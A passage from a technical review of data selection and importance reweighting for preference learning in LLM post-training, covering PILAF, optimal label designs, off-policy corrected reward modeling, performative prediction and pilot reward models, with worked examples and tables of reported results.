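The same cancellation makes the information matrix at the optimum proportional to C, the feature covariance under the tilted policy, so the loss is of order d/n whatever the reward. This is worse than the best target-averaged design. In the two-feature table, making information proportional to variance gives the 100-to-1 allocation, which does no better than an equal split. But PILAF needs neither the features nor a prediction of the target beyond the current policy.

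To test it, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data and then trained it with DPO at beta = 0.1. An 8-billion-parameter reward model simulated the rater and graded the results. In one setting, the simulated rater labelled a large batch of pairs before training, and in the other it labelled new pairs at every training step. The table shows the final reward and the KL divergence from the starting policy.

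| How the pair was sampled | Large batch: reward | Large batch: KL | Every step: reward | Every step: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | -10.16 | 35.20 | -4.96 | 21.50 |
| Best and worst of 8, by DPO's own reward | -10.13 | 32.38 | -5.54 | 12.35 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting policy | -10.51 | 22.86 | -6.42 | 16.46 |
| PILAF | -9.80 | 25.01 | -4.88 | 15.42 |

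PILAF had the highest reward in both settings and a much lower KL than ordinary sampling. In the large-batch setting, it reached the other methods' final reward roughly halfway through training, so Feng and colleagues calculate that it saves over 40% of labelling and computing. That figure applies only to the second round, because in the first round the current policy is the starting policy, so pi_plus, pi_minus and pi are identical and PILAF saves nothing. Over two rounds of equal size, a 40% saving in the second is 20% of the total. Generating a PILAF pair also takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, though that matters little when people do the labelling. Human raters may not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the simulated rater did and the theory assumes.

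In reply, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case where the ideal policy is not among the available ones. Online DPO with PILAF's sampler settles at the starting policy, while training against a separate reward model finds a better one. The error term in the alignment theorem is small only when the estimated gaps are close to the true ones, and in this case no available policy brings them close.

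### Designs aimed at the tilted policy

Two papers from 2026 use the target-averaged criterion directly. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) address the first round, where PILAF does not help. They generate a large pool from the starting policy, assign each pair a sampling probability, and train with DPO on the labelled sample. They prove that, up to constants, trace(C H^(-1)) determines both how well DPO does and how well any method could do with the same design. Their H omits the slope, which their assumptions keep within fixed limits.

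They still need C before they know the reward, so they compute the design as if the starting policy were already the target. They prove that this increases the criterion by at most a factor that depends on the distance between the two policies' parameters. In simulations with small reward differences, this design did almost as well as one based on the true target. Drawing pairs in proportion to their probability under the starting policy did poorly and barely improved with more labels. The starting policy in these tests was highly concentrated, so such pairs kept repeating the same few responses.

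The design also helped with real language models. With 175 comparisons for GPT-2-large on film reviews, it gave more reward at the same KL than arbitrary selection. GPT-4.1 preferred Pythia-2.8B's responses more often when the design had chosen the training pairs, which made up half or 60% of a pool of 160,800 dialogue comparisons. These baselines are weak and the experiments do not include a worst-case design, so they show that selection can help but not how much of the benefit comes from aiming at the target.

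Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They estimate C with a pilot model fitted to earlier labels, then choose which pairs to send to an AI judge whose preferences may differ systematically from people's. If good responses in the pool also tend to have a style the judge favours, quality and bias cannot be separated from the labels. Their method, NAOD, therefore subtracts the information used to estimate the bias before applying the target-averaged criterion.

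The test used 49,635 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, with 17 judges and budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The loss column is in thousandths and is calculated using a reference model fitted to separate human data.

| Selection method | Policy loss | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
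| Most uncertain labels | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Target-averaged, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights and does not depend on the policy. Without constraints on selection, it coincides with the worst-case design. In this experiment it did better than the target-averaged design that ignores judge bias. NAOD's 29% improvement over that target-averaged design comes from handling the bias, so the experiment gives no evidence that aiming at the tilted policy helps by itself. The differences in accuracy on human choices are tiny, even between NAOD and random selection.

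### When the features are not known

The finite-sample guarantees in this literature for ODPO, APO and the preferential design all depend on features that stay fixed while the weights change. Researchers usually obtain these features by removing the last layer of a language model. Training a real reward model also adjusts its earlier layers, which changes the features used to calculate the design. If the original features barely capture a difference, such as whether extra detail is useful or padding, the design does not prioritize pairs that reveal it. Collecting more labels with the same design may then leave the error in place, as with an omitted term in classical extrapolation.

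Du and colleagues' theory includes a penalty for having to learn the features that describe the judge's bias, and this penalty depends on the design. In a simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, NAOD did worse than the simpler target-averaged design when few earlier data were available for learning those features. The two did about equally well when the earlier sample was the same size as the current one, and NAOD did better when the earlier sample was twice as large. In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers used 8,575 earlier human-judge comparisons to construct just two features for quality and two for bias per judge. They did not count these comparisons towards the labelling budget, but a new project would need to obtain them too.

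*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO's solution is independent of the sampled pairs only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, the learned policy depends on which pairs people compared, even with infinitely many labels. A design chosen to reduce random error would then also change the policy that DPO converges to, perhaps for the worse. This strengthens the argument for including pairs that resemble the optimized policy's responses, because a misspecified model fits best where it has the most data.

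There are partial remedies. Das and colleagues extend their analysis from linear rewards to more general classes of limited complexity, and PILAF uses the model's own probabilities instead of a fixed list of features. Developers can also recalculate a design after each batch, though this requires more rounds.

Another response is that KL regularization makes elaborate selection unnecessary, because it limits how far an optimal policy's probabilities can depart from the starting policy's. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this limit to show that sampling from the policy that currently looks best is enough to learn efficiently, without deliberate exploration. The limit can be very loose, but the argument is consistent with a result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, where Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that an uncertainty-based rule gained almost nothing over choosing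 pairs at random once the responses came from the current policy.

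## The case for reweighting the labels already collected

An optimal design determines which pairs people label, but developers who have already spent their labelling budget can still choose how much each pair counts when they fit the reward model. If they give more weight to pairs that the optimized policy would often produce, they can use the old comparisons in place of comparisons drawn from that policy, without paying for new labels.

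### The weight of a pair

The method is called importance weighting. Suppose developers want the average loss over pairs from the optimized policy pi but have only pairs from pi_ref. For a given prompt,

average of loss(y1, y2) over pairs from pi = average of w(y1, y2) loss(y1, y2) over pairs from pi_ref,

where

w(y1, y2) = [pi(y1)/pi_ref(y1)] × [pi(y2)/pi_ref(y2)].

The equality holds because multiplying by w replaces the probability of drawing the pair from pi_ref with the probability of drawing it from pi. The label's probability does not appear in w because, under covariate shift, the labeller's taste is the same for both policies. Language models assign a probability to every response, so developers can calculate w exactly for each labelled pair.

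For a tilted policy, the weight on a pair is w = exp((r_hat(y1) + r_hat(y2))/beta)/Z^2. In the normal example at beta = 0.5, the optimized policy's mean reward is 2, and a pair of responses that both have that reward gets a weight of 55. A pair that both have the starting policy's mean reward gets a weight of 0.018.

### How many comparisons the weights leave

With weights this uneven, a few pairs dominate the fit. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an average with the same variance:

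n_eff = (sum of w)^2 / (sum of w^2).

The average weight is 1, so for large n this is n divided by the average of w^2. In the normal example, let s = 1/beta be the number of standard deviations by which optimization raises the mean reward. The probability ratio for one response is exp(s r - s^2/2), and the average of its square is exp(s^2). A pair multiplies two independent ratios, so

n_eff = n exp(-2 s^2).

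| Shift s | KL from the starting policy | Share of pairs that survive | Effective pairs out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 nats | 60.7% | 30,300 |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 13.5% | 6,800 |
| 2 | 2 nats | 0.03% | 17 |
| 4 | 8 nats | 1 in 79 trillion | None |

Each additional nat of optimization divides the effective sample size by about 55, so exact weighting is practical only for a policy that has barely changed.

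A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power eta between 0 and 1. In the normal example, this gives exactly the weights for a policy shifted by eta × s, so the effective sample size rises to n exp(-2 eta^2 s^2). With s = 4 and eta = 1/4, the effective sample size is 13.5% of n, but the weighted pairs represent a policy that has moved 1 standard deviation instead of 4.

### When the weights change the answer

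Weighting always reduces precision, so it is worth doing only if it brings some benefit. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that the benefit depends on whether the model is misspecified.

If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true label probabilities, the distribution of the inputs does not affect what the fit converges to. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3*. At any single input, the expected loss of a wrong setting exceeds that of the true one by a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true setting therefore minimizes the loss at every input, and also any weighted average of those losses. Ordinary unweighted fitting finds it with enough data, and Shimodaira shows that for large samples no other weighting gives a more precise estimate.

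If the model is misspecified, no single parameter setting fits best everywhere, so the fit is a compromise that depends on where the data are. The best weights for large samples are then the probability ratios. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full ratios, and Shimodaira selects them with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss.

Let x again measure how detailed a response is, in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and suppose that true quality is x - 0.2x^2, which rises until x = 2.5 and then falls. A developer fits a straight line to direct measurements of quality. For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best line is the average slope of the curve, which is 1 - 0.4s when the mean of x is s. Under the starting policy the slope is 1, so the reward model always scores more detailed responses higher. For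 a policy with a mean of 4, the best slope is -0.6, so the reward model should score them lower. More unweighted labels from the starting policy will not correct the sign, just as more data could not remove the bias from the omitted term in the cubic example. Weighting would correct it in principle, but almost no effective data remain at that distance. If the developer knew to add an x^2 term to the model, that would work much better.

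Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthen the case against weighting. They prove that if the model is correctly specified, the error of unweighted maximum likelihood on the target distribution is of order

trace(I_T I_S^(-1)) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the average Fisher information under the source and target distributions. They also prove that no method of any kind can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The formula closely resembles the target-averaged design criterion, and it does not require the probability ratios to be bounded. For a linear model with ten independent features of variance 1, moving the mean of one feature by 4 standard deviations raises the trace from 10 to 26. The developer needs about 2.6 times as many labels, whereas importance weighting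 would need millions of times as many.

Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, unweighted fitting can converge to the wrong answer in cases where weighted fitting converges to the right one. Their guarantee for weighted fitting requires bounded ratios, and their proof that it is the best possible guarantee covers only some specially constructed problems.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a small simulation to show how the distribution of comparisons across response pairs affects what DPO learns. The policy chooses among three responses but has only one adjustable parameter, so it cannot represent every ranking. When the three pairs had unequal numbers of comparisons, DPO came to favour the wrong response and the average reward fell to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, the average reward rose to 1.17 instead.

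Researchers disagree about whether large models are well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that they are flexible enough to be approximately so. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that human preferences generally lie outside what a reward model can represent. Neither paper measures the size of the misspecification, which would have to be large to justify discarding 99.97% of the effective sample.

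### How far accuracy falls on shifted responses

*From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the optimized policy's responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured related gaps for explicit reward models, which have their own output layer for scores, and implicit ones, which use the reward that DPO attributes to a policy.

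They trained explicit and implicit models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. The two kinds were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. Both lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the explicit model was ahead in 95% of those experiments. Across all the shifts they studied, the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

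In one test, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts from the training distribution and changed only the responses, which came from Llama-3-8B before and after iterative DPO. GPT-4 provided the labels. Explicit models again did better than implicit ones. The choice of model also affected later training. After two more rounds of DPO, a policy trained on the explicit model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 13.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.1% for one trained on the implicit model's labels.

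These results do not show how much of the lost accuracy reweighting could recover. Accuracy may fall partly because the comparisons are harder. Two good answers of similar quality produce noisy labels, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with some of them.

### Models that compare two responses directly

Another way to reduce dependence on the data policy is to train a model that compares two responses instead of scoring each one separately. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train such a preference model to predict the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. They then look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. They argue that a preference model, unlike a reward model, "essentially does not" depend on the policy that supplied its data.

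Suppose preferences form a cycle, in which people prefer response B to A, A to C and C to B, each two-thirds of the time. Giving each response a single score can't reproduce these preferences. If every pair is equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. If C is rare, most comparisons of different responses are between A and B, and the fit scores B about log 2 (0.69) higher than A. A preference model can store the three probabilities separately, so with unlimited data it learns the same ones from any policy that produces all three responses.

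Making the model more flexible brings back the well-specified case, but the model still needs data near the target. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an approximate model, the predictions may depend on where the comparisons came from. They also keep a KL penalty, partly because the preference model may be more accurate near the reference policy. Their summarization experiments compare training algorithms and do not test how sensitive the preference model is to its data.

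### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting to the full RLHF process. They observe that the usual reward model minimizes the average loss under pi_ref, even with unlimited data. After the first policy update, the loss under the current policy matters instead, and different parameters may minimize it. So if the reward model is misspecified, even unlimited labels and policy training may not produce the best policy.

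Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), uses the same labelled pairs throughout:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO, for 100,000 sampled responses in the main experiments.
3. Calculate each original pair's probability under the new policy, and retrain the reward model with the resulting weights.
4. Continue training the policy against the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the start of this stage.
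5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 if desired.

Ideally, one would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would be impractical. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with exact weights, the reward model's loss under the current policy approaches the lowest possible value as the number of pairs grows. The error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so the bound is of little use after a large shift. They also note that reweighting does not guarantee that the policy converges to the best one.

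They first tested OCRM on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a bumpy reward function and a reward model with four hidden units, too few to fit the whole function. With unflattened weights, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

The language-model experiments used 278,496 pairs sampled from the starting policy and labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, according to the same gold model. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead of PPO.

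| Task and policy | Starting policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
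| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Three-stage OCRM beat both baselines in every comparison, by wide margins on summaries and narrower ones on chat. Only the first row averages results over several random seeds. In a further test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, and the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three-stage OCRM. The increase in training time was modest, from 549 to 653 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter model.

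It is much less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In all the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising each probability ratio to the power eta = 0.001. The ratio divides a pair's probability under the current policy by a mixture of 90% of its probability under the starting policy and 10% of its probability under the current one. This mixture caps the ratio at 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that is e^100 times less likely under the current policy than under the starting policy still gets a weight of about 0.90. The "corrected" reward model is therefore trained on almost the same loss as the original.

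Their ablation supports the same conclusion. In a single run on summaries, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full OCRM method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from allowing the policy to move further, although weakening PPO's KL penalty alone did not match OCRM. The remaining 1.1-point difference at two stages is smaller than the variation between seeds. In another set of runs, values of eta from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

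The experiments lack a control in which the reward model is retrained with equal weights. A second reward model trained on the same pairs may make somewhat different errors, which could by itself undo some overoptimization. The experiments are good evidence for training in stages with a moving reference, but weak evidence that old labels can represent a distant policy's outputs.

### Approximate weights and synthetic labels

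Weighted preference optimization, introduced in *WPO* (2024), applies a similar idea to DPO. It multiplies each pair's loss by the probabilities the current policy assigns to the two responses, so pairs the policy is more likely to produce count more. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes a basic version that normalizes these probabilities for length. Training treats the weights as constants, since the model could otherwise reduce its loss by making difficult pairs improbable.

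The weight omits pi_ref from the denominator. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is a correct importance weight only if the starting policy gives every response the same probability. Otherwise, it counts the starting policy's common responses twice, once because they appear often in the data and again because the current policy probably still favours them. But it can be used even when nobody knows which model produced the responses. In the six settings of the OCRM experiments, it beat DPO in three and lost in three. For example, its win rate was 47.0% against DPO's 43.7% on Pythia 1B summaries, and 64.5% against DPO's 67.6% on Qwen chat.

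*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) proposes RLP, a method that retrains the reward model on new responses from the optimized policy without asking people to label them. One version trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two responses to the same prompt have in common. The other creates synthetic comparisons by sampling ten responses to a prompt and grouping them by meaning. If at least half fall into one group, it marks a response from that group as preferred to one from outside it.

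On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, synthetic comparisons raised LLaMA-7B's win rate from PPO's 46.8% to 50.2% under a simulated judge, and from 55.1% to 57.4% under human judges. But the synthetic labels matched the simulated annotator only 59% of the time, against 56% for the existing reward model's labels. Agreement among responses is a reasonable sign of quality for a factual question but weak evidence of it for a creative one, and the filter tends to reject open-ended prompts. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 510 characters against 449, so the reward model may have partly learned to favour length.

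When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the synthetic version of RLP, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. Unlike labelling in rounds, RLP adds responses from the target region to the training data without any new evidence of what people think of them.

### Weighting as an aid to learning features

Weighting may also help a neural network learn which features matter. It could help even when the model is well-specified, because the result of Ge and colleagues assumes that fitting finds the best parameters, and gradient descent may take a very long time to find them.

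Higuchi and colleagues study this in a single-index model, where a response is a vector of d independent normal features and its reward depends only on its position u along one hidden direction. A network is trained on a noisy reward y for each response to find that direction. The number of samples this takes depends on the shape of the reward curve. Any such curve is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin u, u^2 - 1, u^3 - 3u and are uncorrelated when u is normal. Early in training, the network detects mainly the lowest-degree polynomial present in the signal. If that degree is k ≥ 2, the number of samples needed grows roughly as d^(k-1).

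For the reward -(u^4 - 6u^2 + 3), a degree-4 Hermite polynomial with its sign reversed, unweighted training needs on the order of d^3 samples, where d is the number of features. Weighting each sample by exp(y/beta) changes the signal from y to y exp(y/beta) = y + y^2/beta + .... The y^2 term contains the degree-2 Hermite polynomial, which reduces the requirement to order d. With 1,000 features, the number of samples needed falls from a billion to a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

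Beta sets the strength of the weighting. A very large beta makes the weights almost equal, so the new signal is faint, while a very small one concentrates training on a few high-reward samples before the network has learned what makes them good. Higuchi and colleagues prove that any fixed beta above a certain threshold works, and that the threshold does not grow with d. Once the network has found the direction, they freeze that direction and refit the output layer with a smaller beta, matched to the policy the developer wants to deploy.

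This second stage needs many more samples as beta falls. If the weights use the observed rewards and the reward curve has ordinary rounded peaks, halving beta requires about 45 times as many samples to keep the same bound on sampling error, with the other factors held fixed. Preference labels do not provide numerical rewards, so in practice the weights would have to come from a pilot reward model. Under the general bound for that case, halving beta requires about 16,000 times as many samples if the fitted reward depends on ten dimensions. An inaccurate pilot can concentrate the weights on a narrow set of responses that it overrates, leaving little data to fit the reward anywhere else.

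## Can the target region be located before the labels exist?

To label the target region in advance, developers have to predict which responses the optimized policy will produce. That policy is pi_ref tilted by a reward model, which depends on labels they haven't chosen yet. If they use a pilot reward model to make the prediction and it is inaccurate, it can misdirect new labels as well as old ones.

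Higuchi and colleagues avoid this circularity by freezing the pilot while they fit a new reward model. Developers could then replace the pilot with the new model and repeat. Higuchi and colleagues consider the problem intractable if the weights and the reward model change together. Their error bound also suggests that labels are needed in more than one place, because the loss depends on how well the data cover the true tilted policy, the learned one, and all the policies in between as the reward changes gradually from true to learned.

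### When a model changes the data it is judged on

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the high rate makes default more likely. They write D(theta) for the data that arise after someone deploys a model with parameters theta. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms that produce models suited to the data those models induce.

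There are two versions of this aim. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible loss when each model is judged on its own data:

theta_opt minimizes the average loss of theta on D(theta).

A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it produces:

theta_stable minimizes the average loss of theta on D(theta_stable).

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly curved and the data do not react too sharply. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most

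(sensitivity of the data) × (smoothness constant of the loss) / (curvature of the loss),

where sensitivity is how far the data move per unit change in the parameters. If this number is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

In preference optimization, unlike in the bank's problem, the formula for the tilted policy gives the data that any reward model will induce. The formula also shows how sensitive those data are to changes in the reward model. If responses have one standard normal feature x and the reward model is kx, the tilted policy has a mean of k/beta. Increasing k by one therefore shifts the mean by 1/beta, and this shift is larger when optimization is stronger, because stronger optimization means a smaller beta.

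The earlier example of a misspecified reward model shows the effect. True quality was x - 0.2x^2, and the best straight line for responses with mean s had a slope of 1 - 0.4s. Suppose developers fit a line to labels from the latest policy only, then apply the full tilt to pi_ref again. The slope changes from k to

1 - 0.4k/beta.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable slope by 0.4/beta and reverses its direction. At beta = 0.5, the factor is 0.8, and the policy's mean goes from 2 to 0.4 to 1.68 and eventually settles at 1.11. At beta = 0.25, the factor is 1.6, and the mean goes from 4 to -2.4 to 7.84, moving further from the stable value each time.

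Smaller updates solve the problem. If developers average each new slope with the previous one, the process at beta = 0.25 settles near a mean of 1.54 within a few rounds. This is also the best policy that a linear reward model can produce, because a policy with mean s has a KL-regularized value of s - 0.2(s^2 + 1) - beta s^2/2, which is largest at s = 1/(0.4 + beta), or 1.54. The first pilot's forecast of 4 was therefore about 2.5 standard deviations too high, even with unlimited labels from the starting policy.

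This error would not arise with a correctly specified reward model and unlimited labels, because the first fit would already be stable. When labels are limited, developers have to decide where accuracy matters most using only an imperfect estimate of the reward.

### Bilevel formulations of preference learning

Bilevel optimization places one optimization problem inside another. In preference learning, the inner problem is to find the best policy for a given reward model, and the outer problem is to choose the reward model that best fits labels on that policy's responses. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues introduced this formulation in *PARL* (2023) because the usual loop does not account for how the data depend on the reward model.

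Chakraborty and colleagues report needing up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks. Their method has to calculate how the best policy would change if the reward model changed slightly. This requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) no longer requires the inner policy to be optimal and instead adds a penalty for falling short. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) also uses a substitute objective that avoids differentiating the best policy.

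For language models, *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the same substitution as DPO, which turns the two problems into one. The gradient is then the usual DPO gradient plus a term that accounts for the policy's effect on the data. *SAIL* reports better results than existing iterative methods on public datasets, with little extra computation.

However, the reward model that best fits labels on the policy's own responses may not be the true reward. The extra gradient term makes the policy more likely to produce pairs whose labels the reward model predicts well. Suppose two responses are equally likely under pi_ref, their true reward gap is 2, and beta is 0.5. The true reward produces a policy that chooses the better response 98% of the time. Most pairs then contain the same response twice, so their labels are coin flips, and the average loss is 0.68. A reward model that puts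 the gap at only 1 produces a more varied policy whose labels are easier to predict, and its average loss is 0.64. Minimizing the bilevel objective therefore favors this wrong reward model over the true reward, even with unlimited labels. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the true reward is performatively stable but not performatively optimal.

The bilevel formulation also still requires labels during optimization, because evaluating the outer objective at a new policy requires preferences between that policy's responses. In Ding and colleagues' version, the model learns from an initial dataset and then generates these preferences itself, but this adds no new evidence of what people want.

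### Generating likely target responses

In practice, developers can approximate the target region by tilting pi_ref with a pilot reward model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, do this by rejection sampling. They draw a response y from pi_ref and keep it with probability

exp((r_pilot(y) - r_max)/beta),

where r_max is the highest pilot score among the remaining candidates. With enough candidates, the responses they keep follow the tilted policy.

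They drew 64 candidates per prompt, kept eight, paired them and used the pilot to label the pairs. For comparison, they used the same pilot to label pairs drawn directly from the starting policy. The table shows how often a PaLM 2-L judge preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries.

| Responses used for each prompt | Pairs per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
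| 8 from the starting policy | 4 | 68.5% |
| 64 from the starting policy | 32 | 68.8% |
| 64 from the starting policy, in a knockout tournament | 63 | 71.1% |
| 8 selected with the pilot | 4 | 71.9% |

Four pairs selected with the pilot did better than 32 pairs from the starting policy. In a three-way choice on the same task, human raters picked the policy trained on selected responses 48% of the time, the one trained directly on the original human comparisons 21% of the time, and the one trained on starting-policy responses 10% of the time.

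This is good evidence that a pilot can find useful responses for training a policy, but weaker evidence about where to collect human labels, because the pilot supplied all the new labels and its mistakes went uncorrected. Liu and colleagues also did not compare policies at the same KL divergence. The selection was fairly mild. Keeping eight of 64 candidates makes any response at most eight times as common as it was in the original distribution, so the KL divergence of the selected responses from that distribution was at most log 8, or 2.1 nats.

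Best-of-N sampling against the pilot can go further, but the number of samples it needs rises exponentially with the KL divergence. The table shows the cost of producing both responses for each of 50,000 comparisons.

| Target KL | Samples per response | Samples for 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 19 | 1.9 million |
| 4 nats | about 150 | 15 million |
| 8 nats | about 8,100 | 810 million |

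If each response has 300 tokens, the last row requires about 243 billion tokens, and the pilot has to score every response. At 4 nats, the cost may still be small compared with paying people for 50,000 comparisons.

At higher KL, it may take less compute to train a trial policy against the pilot, label its responses and then discard it. Training takes a fixed amount of compute, and each response then needs only one sample. This is effectively the first round of multi-round labelling, followed by a restart from pi_ref.

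*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses trial policies to look for reward model errors. Each trial policy searches for responses that the reward model scores above the starting policy's response, but for which the estimates from two reward models are very uncertain. The method assumes that these responses are worse than the starting policy's, adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. A trial policy can therefore expose errors without a large new dataset, but some of the assumed labels may be wrong because an unfamiliar response can be good.

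Borrowing responses from a stronger model avoids both the search and the trial training. Lambert notes that off-policy data can come from any other language model used in post-training. But the stronger model may write in ways that the optimized policy never will. According to Kim and colleagues, their lower bound for labels from a fixed source then depends on how well the stronger model covers the target. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, pairs from Gemini helped only when combined with pairs from the starting policy.

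A G-optimal design needs no forecast because it covers every feature direction, and PILAF samples only slightly beyond the current policy. Both are safer when the pilot is poor, but neither puts most of its labels in a distant target region.

### How accurate does the pilot have to be?

A small example, intended only as an illustration, shows what a pilot with moderate errors can achieve. Suppose responses have two independent features, x1 and x2, each with a standard normal distribution under pi_ref. The true reward is x1, but the pilot is

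0.8 x1 + 0.6 x2.

The pilot has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and wrongly gives positive weight to x2. At beta = 0.5, optimization shifts the policy by 2 standard deviations. The target is then centred at (2, 0) under the true reward and at (1.6, 1.2) under the pilot.

The average squared importance weight again measures how well responses from one place represent another. For these distributions, it is the exponential of the squared distance between their centres. From the starting policy, the squared distance to the true target is 4, so the average squared weight is exp(4), or about 55. From the pilot's target it is

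(2 - 1.6)^2 + (0 - 1.2)^2 = 1.6,

and the average squared weight is exp(1.6), or about 5. Aiming with the pilot therefore raises the effective number of comparisons, out of 50,000, from about 17 to about 2,000.

For a general shift s and correlation rho, the squared distance to the true target is s^2 from the starting policy and

s^2 + s^2 - 2 rho s^2 = 2 s^2 (1 - rho)

from the pilot's target. Aiming with the pilot therefore helps when 2(1 - rho) < 1, which means rho > 1/2. The threshold does not depend on the size of the shift, but the benefit or harm does.

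Developers with a less accurate pilot can aim for a smaller shift. If they shift by t in the pilot's direction, the squared distance to the target is s^2 - 2 rho s t + t^2, which is smallest at t = rho s, where it equals s^2(1 - rho^2). The table gives the average squared weight for a single response when s = 2; for the starting policy, it is 55.

| Pilot's correlation with the truth | Full shift of 2 | Best smaller shift |
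|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,981 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 270 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the shift is small enough, any positive correlation helps, but a full shift with a poor pilot can be much worse than labelling the starting policy's outputs.

Real pilots may often pass the threshold, at least on ordinary responses. If the true and pilot rewards are jointly normal with correlation rho, the pilot picks the better of two random responses with probability 1/2 + arcsin(rho)/pi, which is two-thirds at rho = 1/2. Liu and colleagues' pilot matched 73% of held-out human labels on summaries and 70% on dialogue. Noisy labels usually make a pilot look less accurate than it is, but these pairs came partly from different models and may have been easier to judge than two responses from the same policy. The pilot may also be less accurate among the high-scoring responses it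 selects, because selecting for high scores favors responses it overrates.

The example also overstates the benefit of aiming if reward models generalize well. If the developer knows that the reward is linear in the two features, labels from the starting policy are enough to show that x2 has no value. Aiming matters most when labels on ordinary responses do not determine the reward of distant ones.

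### Responses that the starting policy almost never produces

A pilot can select among the responses that developers generate, but it cannot select a response that never appears. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that labelling the current policy's responses can fail for this reason. In their example, there are only two possible responses, and pi_ref rarely produces the better one. For small beta, there is a constant probability that every policy online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best KL-regularized value for

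exp(1/(8 beta))/2

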